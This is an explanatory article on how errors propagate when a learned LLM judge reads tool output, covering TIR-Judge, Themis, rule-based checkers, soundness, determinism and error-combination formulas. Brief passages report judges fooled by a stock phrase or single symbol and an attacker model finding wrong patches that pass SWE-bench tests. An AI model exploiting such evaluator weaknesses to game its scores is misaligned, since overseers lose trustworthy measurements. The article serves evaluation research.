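# Error Propagation When a Learned Judge Interprets Tool Output

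## How does a judge turn a tool's output into a score?

A judge is a learned model that evaluates responses written by another model. It may score one response on its own (pointwise), choose between two (pairwise) or choose the best of a longer list (listwise). Most judges today are large language models (LLMs), like the models they evaluate. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, list the main uses of judges: supplying the preference signal when developers train a model, picking the best of several candidate answers while a model is running, and grading finished models without human graders.

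When its scores serve as a training signal, a judge is a reward model. The classic kind takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's learned weights. Its training data are pairs of responses, one preferred ($y_w$) and one not ($y_l$), and Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, write the quantity that training minimises as

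$$\mathcal{L}_{RM} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\right)\right].$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the scores have no fixed scale and a single score means little by itself.

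Some judges can run an external program, or tool, such as a code interpreter, calculator or search engine, before they score. The tool's output may be exactly right, but a learned model still decides what to run, reads the output and writes the score. The subject here is how much of the tool's reliability carries through to the score.

### Why text alone falls short

Xu and colleagues give an example of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judging without tools. It had to compare two letters to a friend, A and B, each of which was supposed to be entirely in capitals and contain at least 40 Os. The model counted the Os in A phrase by phrase. It found one in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and two in a sentence that has five. It then gave the total as 23, although its subtotals add up to 26. It counted 20 Os in B, but said that B had more than A and chose B. Code run on the same letters counted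 58 Os in A and 60 in B, and showed that only A was entirely in capitals.

Tokenization, the usual explanation for why language models miscount letters, cannot fully account for the errors. Models process text as tokens, chunks that are often whole words, rather than as letters. But *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) shows that the number of Os in a text is the sum of the Os in its tokens, so a model could in principle store a count for each token and add them up. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) examined five small open models from the Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 families as they counted a repeated word. Simple classifiers could recover the correct count from the models' internal activations almost perfectly, but a block about nine tenths of the way through the network then overwrote it with a fixed wrong answer. In *From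 Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models of the same generation scored close to the 33% expected from guessing on a letter-counting test, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" regardless of the text.

Larger models do much better, up to a point. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a representative frontier model counted list items with only a few errors up to 317, then failed within a narrow band. The limit depends on surface details such as the separator. Another frontier model could count 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. These tests had models answer questions rather than act as judges, and counting list items differs from counting the words of a poem. Still, a judge checking a minimum of several hundred words is working in the range where such limits lie.

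A judge can avoid calculations it might get wrong, or it can hand them to a tool. As an example of the first approach, the prompt for a text-only code reviewer in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) forbids the model to execute code mentally, on the grounds that this is unreliable, and has it look for structural faults such as truncated functions. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) describes the second approach for models that solve problems, where the model writes a program and an outside environment executes it. A judge that does this gains exactness, meaning that the tool returns precisely the result of the call it was given. This does not establish any stronger guarantee for the score.

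### One poem, and four places to go wrong

Xu and colleagues introduce their judge with an example prompt asking for a poem of at least 350 words about eucalyptus trees. A text-only judge puts the response at 392 words and passes it. This is a false pass, in which a bad response gets a good score. The opposite mistake is a false fail.

The judge with a tool checks the requirements one at a time. It confirms by reading that the response is in verse and covers both beauty and uses. To check the length, it writes a short Python program that stores the poem as a string and runs `print(len(response.split()))`, which splits the string at white space and counts the pieces. The program prints 321. The judge writes that the response has only 321 words and fails the length requirement, and its final verdict is that the response does not follow the prompt completely.

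The interpreter contributed three digits. A learned model produced everything else, and there are four places where an error could have entered.

A judge must choose what to test before any code is written. A requirement of "at least 350 words" is ambiguous if the poem has a title, because the title may or may not count. The instructions for a checker in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) include a warning about word limits that apply only to the main body and exclude title lines. A judge that misses such a clause will get an accurate count of the wrong text. It may also skip the test and rely on its own estimate.

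The judge then writes the call, which is the code, expression or query it sends to the tool. Here `split()` treats "sun-baked" as one word, and a dash with a space on either side as another. A larger risk is that the judge copies the poem into the program and drops a stanza, in which case the interpreter correctly counts a shorter poem. In the published example, the line of code shown in the figure lacks its closing bracket, so it would produce a syntax error and no number. Such errors are at least visible, and Xu and colleagues report them at a rate of 1.20% for one version of their 8-billion-parameter judge and 4.95% for the Qwen3 model it started from, given the same tool. These rates don't include programs that run without error but measure the wrong thing.

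The tool itself runs the call. Little can go wrong in counting the pieces of a string, but an interpreter can hit a time limit, and a search engine can return an outdated page or nothing. Li and colleagues blanked 1% of tool outputs during training so that their judge would cope with failed services. Adoption occurs when a tool returns something wrong and the judge carries it into the score.

The judge must still turn the tool's output into a verdict. The tool returns "321" rather than "fails", so the judge has to connect that number with the 350 in the prompt, treat 350 as a minimum rather than a maximum, and compare the two. The judge can arrive at the same score either by misreading the output, where it means to follow the tool but takes 321 to satisfy the requirement, or by overruling it, where it understands the output but goes with its own figure of 392.

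Even when a judge reads the tool's output correctly, that output may not fully determine the score. The pointwise prompt that Xu and colleagues use asks for a number from 1 to 10 but describes only the two ends of the scale. A good poem on the right subject that is 29 words short might deserve a 3 or a 7, and the judge can't tell which from the interpreter's output. Pairwise verdicts avoid that problem, but the judge may have to combine more results. For the two letters, the judge with code received two counts and two true-or-false values. Both counts cleared 40, so the choice depended on the capitals, and the judge correctly chose letter A.

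Researchers have drawn up similar lists for agents, which are LLM systems that use tools to carry out tasks but do not grade anything. *ToolFailBench* (2026) has separate labels for an agent that makes no valid call, one that receives a result but answers with something else, and one that makes up structured data. The second label covers both misreading a result and overruling it.

### Three judges with tools

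Li and colleagues built one of the earlier designs, Themis, in 2023. It is now dated, as its main version started from Vicuna-7B, a small chat model of that year. It had seven tools, including a calculator, a code interpreter and Google search. For each response, Themis produces a thought about whether it needs a tool, an action that calls the tool, an observation containing the tool's output, and a rationale that sums up the evidence. A feed-forward layer, the same kind of component that produces the number in an ordinary reward model, then turns the whole trace into a score. In the notation above, $r_\theta(x,y)$ becomes $r_\theta(x,y,c_{1\ldots T})$, where $c_{1\ldots T}$ holds the thoughts, calls, outputs and rationale.

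The judge interprets the tool's output partly in a written rationale and partly in a layer whose computation nobody can follow by inspection. Training rewards the score for ranking the two responses correctly and the rationale for resembling the example rationales, but no term in the training objective requires the score and the rationale to agree.

In an example published by Li and colleagues, Themis slightly misstates a calculator's result in its rationale. The response to a word problem about fruit contains the line 60 − (2 × 12) = 34, where the right answer is 36. Themis sends the response's equations to the calculator, which flags only that line as wrong. The rationale then marks the calculations for both the grapes and the strawberries as incorrect, although the grape calculation was correct. The mistake made no difference in this case because the response's final total was wrong anyway.

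TIR-Judge, the system behind the eucalyptus example, first appeared in 2025 and builds on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It has no separate scoring layer. The judge writes its score or preference as text, after as many rounds of reasoning, code and output as it needs. Xu and colleagues describe round $k$ like this:

$$(r_k, c_k) \sim J(x \oplus s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus r_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k.$$

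Here $J$ is the judge, $x$ the material it has to judge, $r_k$ a piece of reasoning, $c_k$ a piece of code, $I$ the interpreter and $o_k$ its output; $\oplus$ means "append", and $s_k$ is the record so far. After the last round $T$, the verdict is $a \sim J(x \oplus s_T)$. The interpreter's line has an equals sign because the output is a function of the code, while the lines for the code and the verdict have a tilde because the judge draws them from a learned probability distribution. In the poem example, $o_1$ is 321, which makes the verdict "fails" likely but not certain.

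Training makes the judge more likely to draw the right conclusion from a tool's output, though only indirectly. A run receives the full reward of 1 if the final preference matches the reference label, the format is correct, and the code runs without errors in at most three calls. A correct preference with a fault in format or code receives 0.1, and a wrong preference receives 0. The reward doesn't depend on whether the verdict follows from the output, so a judge that misreads a count but still picks the right response receives the full reward. Xu and colleagues also exclude the tool output from the training loss, to stop the model from memorising what interpreters print. Themis, in its standard configuration, was trained to predict the tool observations.

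In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues at Apple (2025) instead built an evaluation agent by connecting existing models through prompts, without any training. An LLM first answers questions about each of two responses, such as whether the text might benefit from running code. If no check looks useful, the agent falls back on an ordinary text-only judge. If a check looks useful for only one response, the choice between the agent and the fallback is random. Otherwise, the selected checks run, and a final LLM call receives the original prompt, both responses and the results, and picks the better response. The agent often, but not always, agreed with reference labels more than the judges it extended.

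The code-execution tool in Findeis and colleagues' agent already contains a learned model. OpenAI's code interpreter service can write its own unit tests (small programs that try out a piece of code on known cases), run them over several steps and draw a conclusion. The next model receives only that final conclusion, while the first model saw the raw output. Suppose the eucalyptus poem went through this pipeline, and the first model misread 321 and concluded that the poem was long enough. The second model would receive that conclusion, perhaps without the number. It could still disagree because it also has the poem, but it would have to do the counting itself, in text. The agent's fact-checking works in much the same way. An LLM reads the search results for each claim, and the final model receives the claim with a tick or a cross.

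### A rule with no reader

A fixed rule can turn a tool's output into a score without a learned judge. For example, a rule might give 1 if a word counter reports at least 350 words and 0 otherwise, so a count of 321 always scores 0. No learned judge interprets the output, so none can misread or overrule the count.

A programmer still has to decide what to count and write the code that counts it. The programmer does this once for all responses, so a mistake recurs wherever its trigger occurs. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) audited such checkers and catalogued 892 cases involving Markdown formatting and 503 involving code blocks. In one example, a response had five sentences of prose and a code block, but the checker counted eight sentences because it also split the text at the full stops inside the code.

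Fixed rules also cannot check requirements about meaning, or business and legal requirements, so *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to score compliance with them from 0 to 10. For example, no short program can tell whether a poem conveys the beauty of a eucalyptus. Where fixed rules do work, they can also provide labels for training judges. Xu and colleagues used fixed checking functions to label the instruction-following pairs they generated to train TIR-Judge.

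*AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for instruction following, sorts requirements by whether they should be checked by code alone, a model alone, or code with a model's help. Code would check the poem's length, and a model would check its subject. If the length limit excluded an introduction, the requirement would fall into the mixed category, where a model would extract the part covered by the limit and code would count its lines. Because the model runs before the code, it could still extract the wrong lines, but it couldn't misread the count.

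## Which of the tool's guarantees hold for the score?

The word-count rule and the learned judge can start from the same 321. Write $O$ for everything the tool returned, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response. The rule computes

$$S = g(O),$$

where $g$ is a fixed function that a programmer wrote in advance. The judge computes

$$S = J(x, y, O),$$

where $J$ is the learned model.

The guarantees on $O$ carry over to $g(O)$ to the extent that $g$ gives each output the score it deserves. They don't automatically carry over to $J(x,y,O)$, because $O$ is one of three inputs and the model's construction doesn't force it to use $O$ correctly, or at all. In both cases, $O$ itself can still be checked if it was logged.

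"Reliable" can mean several things when people use it of a tool, and each of them reaches the score under a different condition.

### Exactness covers the call, not the question

A tool's output is exact only with respect to the call that produced it. The eucalyptus prompt was about words, but the judge's call, `len(response.split())`, counts the pieces of text between spaces. The interpreter returned that count exactly. Whether it is also the number of words depends on what counts as a word.

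Programs differ in what they count as a word. GNU's *Counting words*, a page in the Emacs text editor's manual, mentions a publishers' convention of dividing the number of characters by five. In Claris' *WordCount* function, a hyphen or an equals sign starts a new word. Signorell's *StrCountW* function for the statistics language R treats everything except letters, digits and underscores as a separator. The string `x=y=1.5` therefore counts as one word in Python's `split()`, three in Claris' function, four in the R function and 1.4 under the publishers' convention. The verdict on the poem could change too, because its 321 pieces would count as 350 words under the publishers' convention if they averaged about 5.5 characters including spaces, which is ordinary for English.

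The judge makes such choices without stating them. When TIR-Judge compared the two letters to a friend, the prompt required "the letter o", but the judge's code, as printed by Xu and colleagues, counted only capital Os. Letter B was partly in lower case, so its count of 60 left out any lowercase os. Both letters still passed the threshold of 40, so the choice did no harm.

A computer can do arithmetic exactly as its number format prescribes and still produce a wrong answer. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that an AI agent wrote to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue $\lambda$ and a matching eigenvector $v$, which must satisfy $Av = \lambda v$. For two-by-two matrices, the program took a shortcut that subtracts the matrix's first entry from $\lambda$. In one test case, both numbers were about $-5.4 \times 10^{23}$. Neighbouring values in the standard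 64-bit format are tens of millions apart at that size, so the computer followed the format correctly when it returned exactly zero for a true difference of around 0.1. The resulting vector did not satisfy $Av = \lambda v$.

The benchmark nevertheless gave this program full marks, using a fixed rule rather than a learned judge. Its two correctness tests both reset the random seed to zero, so they tried the same single matrix of each size. The error was in $g$, which treated passing those tests as stronger evidence of correctness than it was.

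The tool's exactness carries over to the score only if the call measures what the prompt asks for, the judge interprets the output correctly, and the output arrives intact. To save space, Xu and colleagues cut the interpreter's error messages to their last line before passing them to TIR-Judge, so in those cases the judge receives less than the tool returned.

### Determinism

A tool is deterministic if the same call in the same environment always gives the same output. A word counter is deterministic, but a live search engine isn't, because its index changes. If a fixed rule converts a deterministic tool's output into a score, the score is deterministic too. With a learned judge, the score can vary because the judge samples both the call and the verdict. On a second run, it may write a different program and get a different number from a deterministic interpreter, or it may reach a different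 verdict from the same output.

The usual way to make a judge's verdicts repeatable is to pin the model version and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested this by running four judges without tools ten times each over identical comparisons on Google's cloud platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on the Arena-Hard benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. On the comparisons where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, the rate was about 40%. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause but suspects the serving hardware, where rounding can depend on which other requests share a batch. Most of this noise averaged out of Gemini's overall ranking of models, but a single score has no such averaging.

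Higher temperatures make judges less consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. Voting helps, but it takes many trials. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability.

Some judges are fully deterministic. One essay grader in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) gave identical scores on every run at temperature 0. The same study found its judges to be "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction", so a score can be repeatable and still wrong, like the output of a tool with a bug.

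### Soundness and completeness

"Sound" needs a definition before use because the literature uses it in opposite ways. The coding-standards wiki of the SEI, a software research institute, calls a bug finder sound if it raises no false alarms. *23 program analysis*, a set of course slides, calls an analysis sound if it finds every bug. Smaragdakis resolves the conflict in lecture slides by defining soundness as "analysis claim implies truth". Under this definition, soundness rules out false alarms when the claim is "this program has a bug" and missed bugs when the claim is "this program is safe".

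For a judge, the relevant claim is "this response is good". A checker is sound if it never accepts a bad response and complete if it never rejects a good one, in both cases relative to a stated specification.

A checker of program behaviour cannot in general have both and always finish. The course slides prove this by supposing that a tool could always tell whether a program divides by zero. For any program $p$ that contains no division, we could write a new program that runs $p$ and then computes 5/0. The new program divides by zero exactly when $p$ finishes, so the tool could decide whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to every nontrivial property of what programs compute. Designers therefore have to choose which errors to allow.

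*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) shows the drawbacks of the choice. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro decided whether the two pieces of code in each of 20 pairs were equivalent. Another model call translated the code into a list of formal facts, such as which variable is defined on which line. Soufflé, a logic engine, then used those facts to determine whether the pair met a definition of equivalence. The system checks the agent's reasoning by rule and no learned judge reads the result, so it isolates the tool's part of the problem.

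Twelve of the 20 pairs were not equivalent. The agent wrongly called six of them equivalent, and the verifier caught all six errors. The other eight pairs were equivalent. The verifier confirmed three of them and contradicted the agent's correct answer on three more. Sistla and colleagues say the verifier, "though sound", got those three wrong because its analysis was incomplete. On the last two pairs, the agent and the verifier were both wrong because the agent had not fetched all the relevant code.

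In one of the three pairs, the only difference was that a `switch` statement had been rewritten as a chain of `if` and `else`. The available vocabulary of facts could not express the link between the `switch` variable and its cases, so the engine could not establish that both versions branched on the same condition and reported them as different. In all of its errors, the verifier reported equivalent code as different, which soundness with respect to the claim "equivalent" permits.

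The engine's conclusion is also guaranteed to be true only if the facts the model lists are true. Sistla and colleagues check that the conclusion follows from those facts, but leave checking the facts against the real code to future work. As with the word counter, the guarantee covers only what the tool does with its input, so the engine can reason correctly from a false fact and reach a false conclusion.

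An inconclusive result is even easier to mistake for a negative one. In a second experiment, the agent (here on Gemini 2.0 Flash) explained memory bugs in 100 runs, and human reviewers found 88 of the explanations valid. The verifier confirmed 18 of those, or 36 when the model extracted the facts five times, and otherwise returned "don't know". It never confirmed an invalid explanation. Even with five extractions, a judge that treated "don't know" as "wrong" would have failed 52 valid explanations.

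Common checkers make different kinds of errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic rewards. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers are nearly sound, since at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept incorrect code. On 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, an attacker model found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Even with formal proof, which seems the safest case, someone must check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, because Lean certifies only that the proof establishes that statement.

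When a learned judge interprets the checker's verdict, the score stays sound if the judge passes nothing that a sound checker rejected, and complete if the judge fails nothing that a complete checker accepted. A judge that can only lower the verdict therefore preserves soundness but may lose completeness, and one that can change it in either direction guarantees neither. Still, a judge would be right to overrule a "not equivalent" verdict on the `switch` pair, whereas overruling an "equivalent" verdict would make sense only if there were reason to doubt the facts.

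### Wording and style

A word counter's result doesn't depend on a poem's quality or on how confident its tone is. Here too, the guarantee depends on what the tool measures, and some tools are more sensitive to irrelevant differences than their users assume. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. For one configuration, white space and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers in formats it was meant to handle.

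If $g$ is fixed, the score depends on style no more than the tool's output does. A learned judge takes $y$ as input as well as $O$, so style can affect the score without changing the tool's output. To prevent this, the judge would have to satisfy $J(x,y,O) = J(x,y',O)$ whenever $y$ and $y'$ differ only in style. TIR-Judge is prompted to ignore style, tone and fluency unless they affect compliance with the instructions, but prompting doesn't guarantee that it will.

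Judges without tools can be far from meeting that condition. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, judges accepted responses containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase as correct. Averaged over such triggers, the false-pass rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. Those models are now old, and a tool that reported an empty answer might have stopped some of the false passes, but only if the judge gave the report more weight than the phrase.

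### A record that others can check

Unlike a text-only judgment, a tool call leaves a log of a program and its result. Another person can rerun the program to check the logged result, whatever the judge does afterwards. If TIR-Judge had passed the eucalyptus poem, anyone could still have rerun the line of Python and found 321.

The log has to hold the actual call, including its input and output. Agent-as-a-Verifier, Sun and colleagues' system, attaches a digest (a short fingerprint computed from the data) to each recorded tool call. It links claims about the call to that record rather than to the agent's summary. For the faulty eigenvector program, it kept the exact matrix, the returned values and both sides of the failed identity. For a search, the log would need the retrieved page itself, since the live page may change.

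Such a record makes errors traceable but doesn't prevent them. Sun and colleagues ran the system on GPT-5.6 Luna and had it choose among five attempts at each of 36 terminal tasks where some attempts had passed and some had failed. It chose wrongly on six tasks. On two, it verified a failing attempt against the state that the agent itself had left behind. On two others, it rejected the only passing attempt because it read one clause of the task too literally. On the last two, the decisive checks could not run. The certificates showed all of these problems. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that "semantic compilation and evidence auditing remain model-dependent", even though a fixed rule computes the final verdict.

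When a learned judge produces the score, the record ends at the tool's output, one step before the score. An auditor can replay $O$ but can only resample $J$, which may return a different verdict. The judge's written rationale does not complete the record, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the score.

### What a reader of the output can recover

Information theory sets a limit on any score computed from the output alone. Let $Q$ stand for whether the response is good, and let $I(Q;O)$ be the mutual information between $Q$ and $O$, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. If $S$ depends on $Q$ only through $O$, the data-processing inequality states that

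$$I(Q;S) \le I(Q;O).$$

$g$ cannot recover information that the tool's output leaves out. If one 321-word poem is about eucalyptus trees and another is about pines, the tool returns the same number for both, so every possible $g$ gives them the same score. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) explain in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that a judge can safely merge two cases if they deserve the same verdict. Merging the poems is safe when judging length, since both deserve to fail, but not when judging how well they follow the prompt, since they deserve different marks.

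A judge that also sees $x$ and $y$ has a higher ceiling,

$$I(Q;S) \le I(Q;\,x,y,O),$$

and can therefore do better than the tool. It can notice that the poem is about pines, or that the count includes a title.

A word counter can help a judge that already has the poem. By the same mathematics, its output adds no information, because it is computed from the poem, but the standard definition of information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. The judge's power is limited: the poem has 321 words, and the text-only judge put the count at 392. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what a limited observer can work out, and show that computation can create information of this kind. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure for the same purpose.

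A search engine can add information even in the ordinary sense, because it brings in text from outside the prompt and the response. Kumar and colleagues measured how much such text helps by placing source documents directly in the judge's prompt, without a tool. Three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, checked claims with and without the source. Their balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.565 to 0.587 without it and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. A judge's prior knowledge is a second source of information, but evidently a weak one on this task.

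The inequality sets a ceiling but doesn't determine how close a judge gets to it. A judge that reversed every output of a perfect checker would preserve all the information and be wrong every time. More input can also make a judge less accurate in practice. In another of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a plausible but wrong document raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. In Xu and colleagues' tests on IFBench, which has judges choose the response that better follows instructions, Qwen3-8B was right 61.3% of the time from text alone and 52.5% with a Python interpreter. A version trained to use the interpreter reached 74.3%, though the interpreter was just as exact before the training.

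| Property | What has it | Condition for the score to have it | Typical ways of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | A call and its output | The call measures what the prompt asks for, and the judge reads the output correctly | Counting pieces between spaces when the prompt means something else by "words"; scoring from the judge's own estimate |
| Determinism | The tool, in a fixed environment | The judge repeats the same call and the same reading | Sampling; rounding on shared hardware; changing search results |
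| Soundness | The checker, relative to a specification | The checker is sound for the intended requirement, and the judge passes nothing it rejects | False facts in the call; weak tests; overruling a correct rejection |
| Completeness | The checker, relative to a specification | The checker is complete for the intended requirement, and the judge fails nothing it accepts | Treating "not proved" as "false"; overruling a correct acceptance |
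| Indifference to wording and style | The tool, for changes outside what it measures | Responses that differ only in style get the same output and the same score | A checker that trips over notation; a judge swayed by the response's phrasing |
| A record others can check | The log of calls, inputs and outputs | Others can also replay the step from output to score | Keeping only a summary; losing the retrieved page; a sampled verdict |

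## How do tool errors and judge errors combine?

A verdict can be wrong because the tool's output was wrong, because the judge misread it, or both. If verdicts are pass or fail and the judge relies only on the tool's output, basic probability gives the combined error rate. Most judges also look at the response, which changes the calculation.

### A tool and a reader in series

Suppose a tool passes good responses at rate $u$ and bad ones at rate $v$. Both rates include errors in how the tool is called as well as errors in the program itself, so a word counter that is given only half a poem still contributes an error even if it counts that half correctly. The judge reads the output and reports "pass" at rate $a$ when the tool passed the response and at rate $b$ when the tool failed it. A judge that always reads the output correctly has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

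A good response can end up with a pass in two ways. Either the tool passes it and the judge reports the pass, with probability $au$, or the tool fails it and the judge passes it anyway, with probability $b(1-u)$. Adding these, and doing the same for bad responses, gives

$$P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good}) = b + (a-b)u, \qquad P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad}) = b + (a-b)v.$$

The final verdict's discrimination $D$ is the difference between the two pass rates:

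$$D = (a-b)(u-v).$$

Here $u-v$ is the tool's own discrimination, and $a-b$ measures in the same way how closely the judge's report follows the output.

With a perfect tool, a judge with $a = 0.97$ and $b = 0.05$ passes 97% of good responses and 5% of bad ones, so $D = 0.92$. These values of $a$ and $b$ are only illustrative, since estimating them for a real judge takes a separate experiment. If the tool instead passes 95% of good responses and 10% of bad ones, the final pass rates are 92.4% and 14.2%, and $D$ falls to 0.782. Two errors can cancel, as when the judge misreads a false fail as a pass, but at these rates that rescues only one good response in 400, so for practical purposes the errors add up.

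Neither factor can be larger than 1, so a judge that relies only on the tool's output can't discriminate better than the tool. The product also lets us compare repairs: in the example, perfecting the tool would raise $D$ from 0.782 to 0.92, while perfecting the judge's reading of the output would raise it only to 0.85.

In longer chains, the discrimination of each step multiplies in the same way. In Findeis and colleagues' agent, one model read the code interpreter's raw output and another read the first model's conclusion. If each model had $a-b = 0.92$ and used no other information, the chain's overall discrimination would be only about 0.85, even with a perfect interpreter.

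The chance that a pass is right depends on how many of the responses are good, even though discrimination doesn't. With a perfect tool and 1,000 responses, 100 of them good, the judge passes 97 of the good responses and 45 of the 900 bad ones, so only about 68% of its passes are right. If half the responses were good, 95% of its passes would be right. Every wrong pass in this example comes from the judge's 5% chance of turning a fail into a pass. With the imperfect tool, only 42% of passes are right when 10% of responses are good.

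### Several readings in one verdict

A verdict often depends on more than one tool output. When TIR-Judge compared the two letters to a friend, it had to read two counts and two true-or-false values. If a judge makes ten readings and each has an independent 2% chance of error, it gets all ten right about 82% of the time ($0.98^{10}$).

The harm from these errors depends on how the judge combines the results. Suppose a response must meet ten requirements, and the judge fails it if any of them appears unmet. If the judge misreads each result 2% of the time, independently of the others, it fails about 18% of good responses, because one misreading is enough. A response that breaks one requirement passes only if the judge misreads that result and reads the other nine correctly, which happens about 1.7% of the time. A long checklist therefore makes this kind of judge too strict.

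Taking a majority vote over several readings of the same output can correct a judge's error only if the judge doesn't repeat it in most of them. With three independent readings, a 2% error rate would fall to about 0.12%. But a judge that misreads an output because of how it understands the prompt will probably misread it again. Iyengar (2026) models this in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* by giving each response its own probability $q$ that a judge accepts it. If $q$ is always 0 or 1, further votes only repeat the first. For values in between, voting makes the verdict that most calls would give more likely, whether or not it is right.

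Iyengar tested the model on published verdicts from eight ordinary LLM judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, moving from one vote to the majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The increase was proportionally larger for wrong answers, so an accepted answer became slightly less likely to be correct. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using the majority of nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Whether voting helps depends on whether most judges reject most wrong answers.

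### When the judge has its own opinion

The product rule fails once the judge's reading also depends on the response. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, write this dependence into their design for small judges that use a code interpreter or retrieve documents. They split a tool-based check into writing the call, running it and extracting a verdict, and the model receives the problem and the response again when it extracts the verdict. So $a$ and $b$ can each take one value for good responses and another for bad ones:

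$$D = \left[b_G + (a_G-b_G)u\right] - \left[b_B + (a_B-b_B)v\right].$$

$D$ can exceed the tool's discrimination. The same tool, with $u = 0.95$ and $v = 0.10$, has a discrimination of 0.85. Suppose the judge passes half of the good responses that the tool wrongly fails ($b_G = 0.5$) and fails 40% of the bad ones that the tool wrongly passes ($a_B = 0.6$). If it otherwise almost always follows the tool, with $a_G = 0.99$ and $b_B = 0.02$, then $D$ is about 0.89. A judge that overrode the tool badly would have lower discrimination than the tool.

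To see how easily that happens, suppose that the judge forms its own pass-or-fail opinion before it sees the output. The tool is right with probability $t$ and the judge's opinion with probability $j$, and their errors are independent. They conflict when exactly one of them is right, so

$$P(\text{tool right}\mid\text{conflict}) = \frac{t(1-j)}{t(1-j) + (1-t)j}.$$

If a tool is 99% accurate and a judge is 85% accurate, the tool alone is right in 14.85% of cases and the judge alone in 0.85%. The tool is therefore right in about 95% of their disagreements, so even a usually correct judge is nearly always wrong when it disagrees with a much more accurate tool.

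Suppose the tool has accuracy $t = 0.95$, the judge has accuracy $j = 0.80$, and their errors are independent. Only the tool is right in 19% of cases, and only the judge is right in 4%. If the judge overrules a random half of these conflicts, it loses 9.5 percentage points and gains 2, so accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.875. In general, overruling a random share $h$ of conflicts lowers accuracy by $h(t-j)$. The formula holds even if the errors aren't independent, because the cases where both are right cancel in $t-j$.

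Overruling helps only if the judge picks out conflicts in which the tool is more likely wrong than right. In the last example, conflicts where the tool is right outnumber those where it is wrong by 4.75 to 1, so the judge must overrule the tool's mistakes at more than 4.75 times the rate at which it overrules correct outputs. If it overruled half of the mistakes and 5% of the correct outputs, accuracy would rise to about 0.96. For the tool with 99% accuracy and the judge with 85%, the required ratio is about 17.5.

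A judge can't be that selective based only on general confidence in its own view. It needs evidence about the particular case, such as an empty search result or a call that left out a stanza. The threshold also changes if one error is more harmful than the other. If a false pass does nine times as much harm as a false fail, it makes sense to overrule a tool's pass when the chance that the response is bad exceeds 10%.

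Sistla and colleagues' test on 20 pairs of code is a small real example, though it used an agent rather than a judge. The verifier was right on 15 pairs and the agent on 12, and they disagreed on nine. The verifier was right in six of those nine conflicts, which matches the two thirds that the formula gives for accuracies of 0.75 and 0.60. Its answer was "not equivalent" in all nine, so the agent could not have told from the answer alone which three to overrule.

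### One misunderstanding behind the call and the reading

The conflict formula treats the tool and the judge as separate sources of evidence, but the judge writes the tool's call. For example, TIR-Judge's code for the two letters missed any lowercase o's. A judge that believes only capitals count will write code that counts only capitals. The output will then match the number the judge expected, so the judge won't notice that both are wrong for the same reason.

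This example keeps the earlier accuracies of 0.95 and 0.80 but assumes that the judge misunderstands the prompt in 4% of cases, which makes both the tool output and the judge's opinion wrong. In the other 96%, the tool and the judge err independently, at rates that keep the overall accuracies the same.

| | Independent errors | Shared misunderstanding in 4% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and judge both wrong | 1.0% | 4.2% |
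| Wrong when they agree | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Cases in conflict | 23% | 17% |
| Judge right in a conflict | 17% | 5% |

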